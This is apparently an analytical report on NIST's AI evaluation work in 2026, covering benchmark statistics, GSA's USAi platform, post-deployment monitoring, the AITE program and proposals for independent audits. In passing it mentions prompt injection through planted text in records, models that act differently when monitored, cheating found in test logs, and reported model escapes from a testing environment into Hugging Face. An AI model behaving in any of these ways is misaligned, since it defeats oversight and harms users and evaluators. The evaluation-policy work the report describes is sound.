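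The report also highlights the top model on each benchmark, even where the lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive, but the printed standard errors imply a margin of error of about 7.6 points. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison might settle the order, but the report doesn't include one. On a 30-question math test, CAISI gives GPT-5.5's score as "100.0 ± 0.0", the false certainty that Bowyer and colleagues had warned about. A Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 would extend down to 89%.

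For its overall rankings, the Center uses item response models, which share some of the weaknesses of GLMMs. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may rank AI models unreliably when there are few of them or their abilities form clusters. The Center fitted its rankings to 35 models and didn't name its estimation method, so outsiders can't easily tell how far this warning applies. In May, the Center promised a fuller account of the method "in the near future", and NIST had promised more publications on statistical models in AI 800-3. In early December, NIST's AI news page, which went back to February, listed neither.

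Several researchers outside NIST, including Arawjo and Costa, have cited AI 800-3. Arawjo reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers included any statistics, so most evaluators could improve their reports considerably without a GLMM, by printing a margin of error and saying whether it applies only to the questions in the test.

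## From March 2026: help for federal agencies that test their own AI

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants an AI model to summarize the medical records in disability claims so that its examiners can decide claims faster. A model's score on graduate-level science questions, even with a correct margin of error, is weak evidence of whether the model will miss a diagnosis on page 212 of a file. The agency has to test the model on its own old claims to find out. Once examiners start using the model, the agency also has to keep checking whether the summaries get worse.

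The Action Plan asked NIST for guidelines and resources to help agencies test their own AI. The draft guide AI 800-2 meets part of that request, but the Center wrote it mainly for technical staff. The Center offers agencies more direct help through an agreement it signed in March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying.

### USAi, GSA's platform for trying AI models

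GSA launched USAi in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan. At launch, GSA called it an "evaluation suite" and said agencies could use it to find a model's strengths and limitations before deciding what to buy. By April 2026 it offered models from OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic, according to Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). An agency can compare them without signing a contract with each company or putting each product through a separate security approval.

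FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) describes the platform's three parts. Federal employees can use all the models through a single chatbot, and an agency's own software can send work to the models automatically, for example to process a large batch of documents. The third part, the console, lets managers decide who may use which model, track costs, and compare models on standard tests or on tests the agency writes itself.

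With a custom test, the benefits agency could run 150 old claims through three models and compare the summaries. Running the models is easier than preparing the test. Someone has to pick claims that represent the agency's caseload, including long and messy ones. Examiners have to list the facts a good summary of each claim must contain. The agency also has to decide in advance how many omissions it can accept, and whether missing a cancer diagnosis should count for more than missing the date of an appointment. Massimiliano Claps, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told FedTech that agencies would gain more from USAi if it came with guidance, training and advice.

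The published figures for how many agencies use the platform don't quite agree. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedTech in December 2025 that more than 20 had it, but the April 2026 budget request cited by Nextgov gives 15 and mentions a waiting list. In June, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said more than 25. MeriTalk reported that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk but gives the number as 16. In these accounts, neither Whitman nor Lynch names the agencies or gives an example of a test that an agency ran.

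### The agreement between the Center and GSA

On March 18, 2026, the Center and GSA announced a memorandum of understanding to improve the testing of AI on USAi. They described the work in two separate announcements, NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) and a release from GSA. Together, they promised:

- help for GSA in evaluating advanced models, choosing benchmarks and interpreting the results
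- hands-on tests of models in real federal work
- guidelines for assessing an AI system before an agency deploys it
- tools for agencies to measure how well a system performs once it is in use
- evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use for their own missions

NIST explicitly tied the agreement to the Action Plan's request for agency guidelines. The agreement could also cover how well people work with an AI system, which AI 800-2 leaves out. A hands-on test at the benefits agency could show whether examiners catch a bad summary or rely on it to decide the claim.

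Even a short checklist could help an agency with no professional testers. It might cover whether the test cases came from the agency's own files, whether the vendor could have seen them beforehand, and whether anyone had read the answers that the automatic grader marked wrong. Many agencies could answer these questions without a statistician, and doing so would prevent some of the most expensive mistakes.

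Neither announcement gave a date for any of this. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not respond to questions about how GSA was evaluating AI at the time, what scoring rubric it would use, and whether it would make the assessments public.

FedScoop also couldn't tell whether the joint tests would look for the ideological bias that President Trump's order on "woke" AI targets. GSA was then circulating a draft contract clause that would give the government a right to evaluate vendors' AI systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Such a right would be useful for more than checking ideology, since an agency that wants to test a product thoroughly may need the vendor's cooperation. On October 1, GSA issued a policy on AI in new contracts for immediate use. The policy incorporated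 some of the public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), so its terms may differ from the draft's.

### What agencies had received by December 2026

None of the promised guidelines, checklists or tools appears to have been made public by early December 2026, more than eight months after the announcement, and there is no public record of an agency using them. NIST's list of the Center's updates, which runs to about June, includes the agreement but no later guidance for agencies. The Center's home page didn't mention any on November 24.

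The Center and GSA may have given drafts privately to the agencies on USAi. That would help those agencies but not the ones outside the platform, and the Action Plan called for NIST to publish its guidelines.

NIST's other new work doesn't fill the gap. The testing program it announced in July starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). A public safety agency might learn something from the program, but the benefits agency would still have to write its own test. The draft guide NIST opened for comment in November is about uplift.

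GSA, meanwhile, was offering to do more of the testing itself. In September it introduced prices for USAi, a platform fee plus the cost of use. In October Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, said that GSA handles the "boring work" of acquisition and testing so that agencies can "turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). Palmer also said that GSA was standardizing telemetry, the automatic records of how a system runs. Those records could become part of the promised tools for measuring performance in use, though Palmer did not present them that way.

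Central testing makes sense for problems that are the same at every agency. If GSA finds that a hidden instruction in a document can hijack a model, 25 agencies don't need to repeat the test. But GSA can't tell the benefits agency what a good summary of a disability claim looks like. The White House had asked for help with evaluations that agencies conduct themselves, so a service that tests on their behalf meets only part of that request.

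Palmer had a good argument against long trials: AI improves so fast that the results may be out of date by the time an agency has them. This argument applies much less to the test itself. Once the benefits agency has 150 claims with lists of the facts that matter, it can use them to test each new model. Examiners would still have to check the summaries, but they could do that in days or weeks. Help building a reusable test may therefore be worth more to an agency than a report on any particular model.

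### NIST AI 800-4 and monitoring after deployment

The Center did publish a report in March 2026 on the other half of the agency's problem, noticing when a system gets worse. The definition of monitoring given earlier comes from this report, NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues.

The Center's staff began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories. They also asked three language models to propose categories from the papers' abstracts, and used the answers to revise the draft. Then they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from the Consortium. At the Consortium workshop, participants proposed their own categories before they saw the Center's, which reduced the risk that they would simply agree with the staff's. The collection of papers grew to 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by category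 and by the kind of problem described.

The result is six categories. In the table below, the examples are invented for the benefits agency, and the difficulties come from AI 800-4.

| Category | What the benefits agency might check | A difficulty with monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether summaries still include the important diagnoses | There is often no reliable set of correct answers to compare with |
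| Operations | Whether the service stays fast when many examiners use it at once | Different parts of the system keep separate logs |
| Human factors | Whether examiners still open the records or rely on the summary alone | Researchers know little about how people and AI systems change each other's behavior |
| Security | Whether text planted in a medical record can hijack the model | Some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
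| Compliance | Whether the system handles health data lawfully | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of claimants lose benefits more often than before | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case |

Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, and security came up relatively less often. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be under-researched. That is plausible, but the difference also depends on who attended the workshops, and the participants were not a random sample of people who run AI systems.

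#### The problems that participants described

Many of the difficulties apply to every category. The most basic is that organizations have no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and some didn't know what they should do if they found an anomaly. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools.

An agency may know what to look for and still be unable to see it. Outside vendors control much of the system, and participants complained that they couldn't tell what these companies did with their data. Some employees use AI on personal accounts or devices, where their employer can't see it. Better records would help, but to check its summaries, the benefits agency would have to keep logs full of claimants' medical details and protect those logs too.

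User feedback is easier to collect but can mislead. One participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and unhappy users to be the most likely to reply. A rise in complaints from examiners may therefore mean that the model got worse or that more examiners noticed the survey.

Participants also described problems with money, staffing and procedure. Vendors add features to existing products faster than customers can work out how to monitor the new features. People who can do the work are hard to hire. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research that found many federal agencies short of the capacity to oversee algorithms. One participant said an organization can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on human subjects, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

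#### Why a survey of problems is not yet a guideline

Agencies can't wait for researchers to settle all this. Rao and colleagues note that a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. The memo also requires an agency to stop using an AI system if it can't properly reduce the system's risks. An agency that monitors poorly may not know when it has to stop.

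AI 800-4 explains why this is hard but doesn't tell an agency how to do it. Suppose the benefits agency's tests before purchase found a serious omission in 5% of summaries. After deployment, an examiner checks 50 summaries a month, and one month five of them (10%) have a serious omission. The model may have got worse. But if its true error rate were still 5%, the examiner would find five or more such summaries by luck in about one month in ten. If the examiner had checked 200 summaries and found 20 with serious omissions, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because a 5% error rate would produce 20 or more in less than one month in 200.

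A guideline would help the agency decide how many summaries to check and how often, how large a rise should prompt an investigation, and who has the authority to switch the system off. AI 800-4 lists these as gaps or open questions. Participants wanted thresholds for when to act but had no agreed way to set them, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They were also unsure how to combine human checks with checks by another AI model. Using a second model would let the agency cover every summary but would add that model's own errors.

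The survey is still useful groundwork because it gives agencies and researchers common names for six kinds of monitoring and shows NIST what people want next. On its publication page for AI 800-4, NIST highlights practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods, but no such guidance seems to have come out by early December.

The timing also limits how far AI 800-4 can count as a response to the Action Plan. The workshops predated the plan, and the Center stopped adding papers in June 2025. When the survey appeared, its evidence was about nine months old, and participants had named the field's speed of change as one of their main problems. Four of the eight authors had left NIST by then, which probably made it harder to turn the findings into instructions.

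### The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan

The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, checked how much of the whole plan the government had carried out by August 27, 2026. Its report, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counts 103 recommendations and sorts them by what the public record shows.

| Status on August 27, 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
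| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

"Completed" means that an agency finished a public administrative product, such as a document or a program, whether or not the product worked. "Not publicly verifiable" may include work that was done but is confidential. The Wilson Center found the strongest record where a department could satisfy a recommendation just by issuing something. A guideline or checklist for agencies is that kind of product, so its absence is harder to excuse than the absence of something like a finished power line.

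The Wilson Center was more positive about model testing. It cited the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as evidence that NIST's Center had a working evaluation function. But it found that the public record did not yet show how agencies used the results to buy AI, protect critical infrastructure or make other decisions. It attributed this gap to the AI industry's own confusion about how relevant benchmarks are.

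A simpler explanation, at least for buying, is that the three reports are about Chinese models, and none of the companies Nextgov listed on USAi in April is Chinese. An agency choosing between OpenAI's and Google's models to summarize claims would find some scores for American models in the reports, but they come from tests of hacking, programming, science and mathematics. The reports could help an agency decide to keep Chinese models off its network, and that decision might never become public.

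### Lessons that agencies don't write down

Agencies might learn from each other if the Center's results don't reach them in a usable form. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on April 13, 2026, that they were poorly prepared to do so. GAO examined GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and found that none of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

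OMB had already told agencies in April 2025 to share what they learned about buying AI through an online repository that GSA would build. Officials at the four agencies, including GSA, told GAO that they weren't prepared to contribute because their own policies didn't require them to collect lessons.

This problem affects evaluation as much as purchasing. If the benefits agency finds that a model handles typed records well but misreads scanned ones, another agency with many scanned forms would want to know before it signs a contract. Without a written record, the second agency has to run its own test, and the first has to repeat its test once the employees who ran it have left. The wasted effort is growing because agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's account of the GAO report.

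GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require officials to collect lessons, including contract clauses that had worked well, and submit them to the repository. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports that all four agreed. If officials include their test results, the Center could also use the repository's real cases to build its guidelines.

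## March to August 2026: companies, universities and independent evaluators in NIST's work

The Center has little money and no power to compel anyone, so it relies on outsiders for many of its models, tests and specialists. In March 2026 NIST gave its advisory committee a list of these partners, sorted by the type of agreement each had signed.

### How outsiders take part

Three frontier developers had memorandums of understanding with the Center by then. The developers give the Center early access to their models and waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid jailbreaking. They get the test results in confidence and can use them to improve their safeguards.

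Universities, research institutes and independent evaluators (organizations that test models they did not build) sign CRADAs or similar data agreements. NIST named seven partners: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents; Scale AI, a data company; the research institutes RAND and CSIS; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; Carnegie Mellon University; and the University of Illinois. Their agreements give the Center private benchmarks, which developers are less likely to have trained on, and proprietary data that helps it track how AI is spreading. The Center can also share benchmarks it has improved. NIST did not list access to unreleased models among the benefits for these partners, so an evaluator such as METR presumably still has to get that access from developers.

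Some companies may work for the Center as contractors. In March 2026 NIST looked for firms to host open-weight models for the Center's national security tests. According to CDO Magazine (2026), it wanted hosts that could set up new models quickly, run them accurately and offer a large library. The choice of host can limit a test, as Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 did in July. A host that stored prompts would also have a copy of the Center's private questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* notes that NIST did not want hosts to retain such data.

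Anyone can respond to a public request for comments. NIST received about 400 submissions in response to its request about the security of AI agents. It also held a workshop on how to classify the ways agents use tools. People who comment have the least influence, because NIST can ignore their comments and often doesn't publish them.

### The renamed Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium has by far the most members, more than 290 organizations by NIST's count in March 2026. They include state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. NIST was already using the consortium's new name on its website that month but did not announce the change until May 29, ten months after the Action Plan.

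NIST said the Consortium would continue some of its earlier work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. Six task groups will do the work.

| Task group | What it is to produce |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | A "zero draft", meaning a thorough first draft of a standard, which private standards bodies can then develop. It should help people check whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use |
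| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in NIST's existing program on that subject (ARIA) |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked list of gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. The group works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder |
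| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared insights on new ways to measure and evaluate AI in this area |

Two of the groups have existing work to build on, since by March NIST had already published outlines of zero drafts on testing and on the documentation of datasets and models. The group on measurement methods has less to build on. The Center had published a list of open questions in January, but the White House asked for usable techniques and metrics, which a second list would not provide even if it were better and drew on more organizations.

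Only the chemical and biological group deals directly with a severe risk from frontier models. NIST carried it over from the old Consortium and has promised only that it will exchange insights, not that it will produce a test or guideline. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) reports that the official notice of the renaming also covered cybersecurity, monitoring after deployment and the authentication of digital content. None of these has its own task group. PolicyRisk adds that NIST may set up separate groups for national security research and would alone decide who joins them. Most members may therefore be unable to see the most sensitive work.

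#### Terms of membership

Any organization, including a foreign one, may apply if it can contribute expertise, data, models or products, but individuals can't join on their own behalf. NIST wants members with skills in fields such as security, economics and psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities). It screens applicants and then admits them in the order they applied, which does nothing to balance AI developers against the people who test their products.

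Each member of NIST's AI Consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and existing members have to sign an amendment. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement must name everyone who takes part, even those who help only informally or briefly. A university that wants to bring in a graduate student for a month must wait until NIST returns a signed amendment naming the student.

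The amended agreement also limits members' public comments about the Consortium to one prepared statement. A member can say that it is working with NIST on measurement science, but must add that NIST does not endorse any product. Members may share news about NIST's AI work on social media only if NIST published it first. They should also send NIST drafts of opinion pieces for clearance, though this presumably applies only to pieces about the Consortium, which NIST doesn't specify.

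Some of this is sensible, because a company could easily use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its chatbot. But the rule covers criticism as well as advertising, so members would not be free to speak up if a task group stopped meeting or a few large companies dominated it.

In May, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the Consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since it began in 2024. NIST promised on its website that the Consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Some of that work has become public in other ways, such as through the 2025 workshop on monitoring.

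#### The restart in August 2026

At the end of July, NIST expected the Consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had happened before then. NIST (2026) had planned to begin reviewing new applicants within 60 days of the May notice and to review more about twice a year.

The Consortium appears to have published no new membership list, meeting record or finished product by early December. The public can therefore see how it is organized, but not whether it has produced any new measurement science. The task groups may be working in private, and four months is a short time to write a standard. NIST was still inviting applications in October, on a page that now calls the subject "super intelligence", and it planned to give members the complete list of the Consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes.

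### Were the twice-yearly meetings held?

The White House asked for regular meetings of agencies and researchers on building AI evaluations. NIST has held many events since July 2025, but none that it has publicly described quite fits that request.

The closest was in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The Center hosted government bodies from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and people from industry and technical organizations, to discuss good practice and open questions in automated evaluation. The network published a list of both in February 2026. This was a working meeting on the right subject, and other evaluators could use the list. However, NIST describes the meeting as an exchange with foreign partners and mentions no other US agency among the guests, so an agency trying to test its own benefits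 chatbot would have had no obvious way to take part.

The public webinars NIST listed under this request match it less closely. The April webinar, on building measurement tools into systems of AI agents, was at least about evaluation, but it was a lecture with over 1,000 registrations.

The Center leads a taskforce on national security risks, which included more than ten government agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. The taskforce has the opposite problem from the San Diego meeting, because outside researchers have no regular place in it. NIST also planned online roundtables with the White House science office on what stops hospitals, banks and schools from adopting AI. These were meant to help the Center choose evaluation projects, not to teach agencies to build tests.

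The Center has met with researchers and with agencies, but there is no public evidence that it brought the two together twice a year. A joint meeting would be especially useful because agencies have real tasks and old cases with known outcomes, and researchers know how to turn such cases into a valid test.

### OpenMined and testing without seeing the data

On March 27, 2026, the Center signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes free software for working with data that belongs to someone else. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, to study how to test AI rigorously when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

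Suppose a university wants to know how well an open-weight model summarizes medical records. A hospital has 2,000 suitable records and can't let them leave its computers. With PySyft, the test would typically go like this:

1. The hospital keeps the real records on its own server and gives the university a mock set, with the same format but invented patients.
2. The university writes a program that runs the model and scores its summaries, and tries it out on the mock records.
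3. The university sends the program to the hospital, where someone reads it to check what it does and what it would send back.
4. If the hospital approves, its server runs the program on the real records.
5. The university receives only the agreed result, such as the average score and its margin of error.

The program runs where the records are stored, so the university never has a copy of them. The same approach can keep a benchmark's questions secret, because the organization that holds them can run other people's models on its own server and release only the scores.

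A closed model is harder to test on the hospital's records, because the hospital won't hand them over to the developer and the developer won't give the hospital a copy of the model. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't normally look into. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. Once both parties have checked the statement, the hospital supplies the key to its encrypted records and the developer supplies the key to its encrypted model. The test runs inside the enclave, and only the score comes out. NIST has not said whether its work with OpenMined will use enclaves.

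#### What trust remains

All of these methods still require trust. In the first version, the hospital relies on its own reviewer to spot a program that leaks data. Even a program that isn't designed to leak data can reveal it through its results. If the university gets an average score for all 2,000 records and then for the same records minus one, it can work out the missing patient's score from the difference. The hospital can prevent this by limiting the number of runs or by adding a little random noise to each result, though the noise makes the results less precise.

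The university has to trust that the hospital ran the program on the real records and described those records accurately. With an enclave, everyone also relies on the company that made the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. A signed statement can show which model file ran in the enclave, but not that the developer sells the same model to its customers.

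A more basic difficulty is that evaluators can't read the raw answers. A tester who gets back only a single score would miss both the cheating the Center found in its logs and the grading mistake the labor department found in its test. The hospital could have its own staff read a sample of the summaries and report any problems, which would help a lot but take up their time.

NIST mentions measuring how much AI raises people's productivity as one use for the research, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The method could be just as important for evaluating dangerous capabilities, because a biosecurity group may have questions too hazardous to give to a company, and the company may be unwilling to share an unreleased model with anyone.

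### The AI Technology Evaluation program

NIST also addresses the problem of secret test data by holding the data itself. On July 27, 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE), in which it tests models on data their developers have never seen. A division of the Information Technology Laboratory runs the program, separately from the Center.

It began with three tests of models that can read both images and text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the tasks and the number of trials, and its *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of one open model from autumn 2025, identified only as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column, which is not from NIST, shows what a model could score without looking at the images.

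| Field | Task | Trials | Example model's score | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Look at part of a chart of electrical measurements and give the probabilities that it shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 or lower |
| Genomics | Look at DNA sequencing data and decide whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
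| Public safety | Look at three video frames and decide whether they show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | 0.07 | Depends on how NIST weights the two kinds of error |

A quantum dot is a tiny structure that traps single electrons, and setting one up takes an expert many rounds of adjustment. NIST wants to know whether AI could do this work. The 0.22 is the score for assigning a probability of one third to each possibility every time, assuming NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities in the usual way. If it does, the example model scored worse than this uniform guess.

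The genomics test works as follows. A laboratory reads a person's DNA in small pieces, and software lists the places where it differs from a reference genome. Experts then have to check that list. NIST (2026) picked difficult regions of the genome, and asks the model whether the list for each region is all correct. The score is the average of two error rates:

score = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

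A miss is when the model accepts a list with an error in it, and a false alarm is when it rejects a correct list. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 lists were correct. A model that always answered "all correct" would be right 90% of the time, but it would miss every error and raise no false alarms, so its score would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as for flipping a coin. Averaging the two rates stops a model from scoring well just because one answer is more common.

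The example model's 0.56 is worse than a coin flip, and NIST's 95% interval of 0.549 to 0.572 rules out bad luck. Reversing every answer would have produced a score of 0.44. Perhaps the model consistently misread some feature of the images, or misunderstood the prompt. Either way, the results show that NIST's system works from beginning to end, but they reveal almost nothing about the best models of 2026.

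#### Who can enter

Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, either by submitting a model or by supplying data and a task. Those who supply a dataset get measurements of leading models on it without running the test themselves, which could suit a federal agency with good records but no testers. Organizations that submit a model learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government material. It will publish the results and name the organizations that submitted models.

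NIST (2026) plans to introduce the program in four phases, the first of which allows only a "very limited number" of outside tests and models. It aims eventually for hundreds of tests and full automation but has set no dates, because the pace depends on its own capacity and on how many people want to take part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gave August as the scheduled start of testing, but in mid-August the results page still listed only the example model.

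#### What withheld data can and can't do

Withholding the test data is the most reliable way to stop a model from memorizing the answers, and it also keeps developers from tuning a model to the questions. The protection is strongest when NIST runs the model on its own computers, because if a company ran it, every question would pass through the company's servers. Even without seeing the questions, a company that submitted many versions could gradually learn what raises its score.

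Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Researchers often find wrong answers in public benchmarks after using them for a while, but with AITE they have to rely on NIST and the data's owner to find them. NIST also warns against expecting scores on new tasks to be similar to scores on the few tasks tested.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the timing of the launch to reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. But none of AITE's first three tests would have revealed that danger. AITE measures whether models do useful work, so far on fairly narrow scientific and safety tasks.

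NIST calls AITE a testbed, but it doesn't test AI in real-world settings, as the Action Plan intended for the testbeds it wanted the Department of Energy and NSF to fund. Testing a model on stored images on a NIST computer doesn't show how it would perform with a muddy camera or an impatient operator. NIST's program therefore can't replace the two agencies' testbeds, although a farm or hospital testbed could supply AITE with very good data.

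### What independent evaluators did with the Center, and without it

NIST's list of partners includes independent evaluators but doesn't describe what each one contributed to the Center's work. Their clearest influence is through benchmarks such as CVE-Bench, which researchers at the University of Illinois created and whose instructions the Center rewrote to close loopholes. An agreement lets the Center share improved benchmarks, so other testers can use the corrected versions. Scale AI's later work with the Center was on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

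Evaluators do much of their best-known work directly with companies, because the companies have the unreleased models. METR tested GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI before the model's release in August 2025. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. This requirement doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings, but an evaluator in this position depends on the company for the model, inside information and permission to publish, and will probably want to test the next model too.

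The Center also depends on companies for access, but not for income, and it can turn to security officials if it finds something alarming. An independent evaluator has more freedom to choose its questions and may have more experience with a particular kind of test. Working on unreleased models through the Center would give evaluators some protection if they displeased the developer, but nothing NIST has published indicates that they can do this.

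European rules give evaluators somewhat more leverage. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. Companies use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. No US federal rule called for such access.

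### The proposal for an evaluation clearinghouse

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to stop AI developers from choosing who tests their models. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on September 28, 2026, they point out that nobody relies on a carmaker's own view of how safe its cars are, and that public companies must use auditors accredited by an independent board. AI safety claims, they write, still rest on tests by the developer or by a firm the developer picked.

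They propose a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditing firms. It would accredit the firms against minimum standards, and the government would oversee them directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits. The clearinghouse would choose which accredited firm audited each developer, so firms would have no reason to please a developer to get hired again, and new firms could earn income without connections at an AI company.

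Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to have private firms do the technical work of testing under federal supervision. They would prefer an independent federal agency to do the testing itself, or at least regard that as the obvious alternative, but they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made it less workable by weakening agencies' independence and expertise.

(The Federation isn't a complete outsider, since it joined NIST's Consortium when that opened in February 2024, as Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024) records.)

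#### Arguments against it

The plan's weakest point is that it is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, so careful companies would pay for a system that careless ones avoid. Companies would need some benefit from opting in, such as easier sales to the government or cheaper insurance. Garcia and Siegel Singh's own comparisons support a mandatory system, because a drug company can't opt out of the rules on testing drugs.

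Accreditation may also be premature. NIST already runs a voluntary program that accredits testing laboratories in other fields, where an inspector can check a laboratory's work against an established procedure. For AI, even the Center's guide to simple benchmark tests was still a draft in December 2026. Official approval of a weak test could be worse than no approval, since buyers and lawmakers would trust it. It would be safer to accredit evaluators for competence, security and independence, and to leave the choice of tests open. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar approach, which would require assessors to have good security and a record of red teaming, and would keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology.

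Having a clearinghouse assign auditors could make some audits worse. An auditor that has worked with a company for two years knows its systems and staff, while a newly assigned one may spend most of a short testing period learning them. Few firms can test whether an AI system would help with biological weapons, so the clearinghouse might have only two or three to choose from. It could rotate auditors every few years instead of picking one for each audit, which would preserve most of the expertise but make the auditors somewhat less independent.

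Some advocates of outside testing prefer more competition. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues in *Innovation and the AI Assurance Marketplace* for a market that rewards evaluators for rigor and for improving their methods. Markets can reward rigor when customers want accurate results, but a developer buying an audit may want a reassuring one, which is the problem Garcia and Siegel Singh hope to solve. The market would work better if insurers or large buyers chose the evaluator.

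Federal oversight also carries a political risk. If presidents can pressure an agency that tests AI, they can pressure a clearinghouse that the government oversees. Private auditors would be one step further from that pressure, but whoever controlled accreditation could still decide which of them stayed in business.

By 2026 there was at least some demand for outside checks. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress had moved toward independent verification. Fathom has an interest in describing a trend, and companies can support verification in general while opposing any plan that would not let them choose the verifier.

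A clearinghouse would also leave the government short of its own experts, and it would need some to judge the auditors. Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would address that with a federally funded research center for the Department of Commerce. The center could recruit from the same pool of people as industry and would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks itself. It would cost the government more than a system financed by fees, but it could start work on better tests without waiting for developers to opt in.

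## May to November 2026: tests of unreleased models and the limits on publication

Most independent evaluators have to ask a developer each time they want to test an unreleased model. The Center has standing agreements for this, and in May 2026 it signed more, which gave the government access to more of the most capable models. Over the next six months, the White House gave security officials the lead on frontier models and told the Center to stop publishing its model reviews, so the public learned less about these models.

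### The May 2026 agreements

On May 5, the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting models since 2024, and MeriTalk reports that the Center had renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Center then had agreements with five companies, but not with Meta.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center can test the companies' models before and after their public release. Developers frequently give the Center versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where a weapons expert can ask questions that are secret. Staff from other agencies can take part, or give feedback through the national security taskforce that the Center leads.

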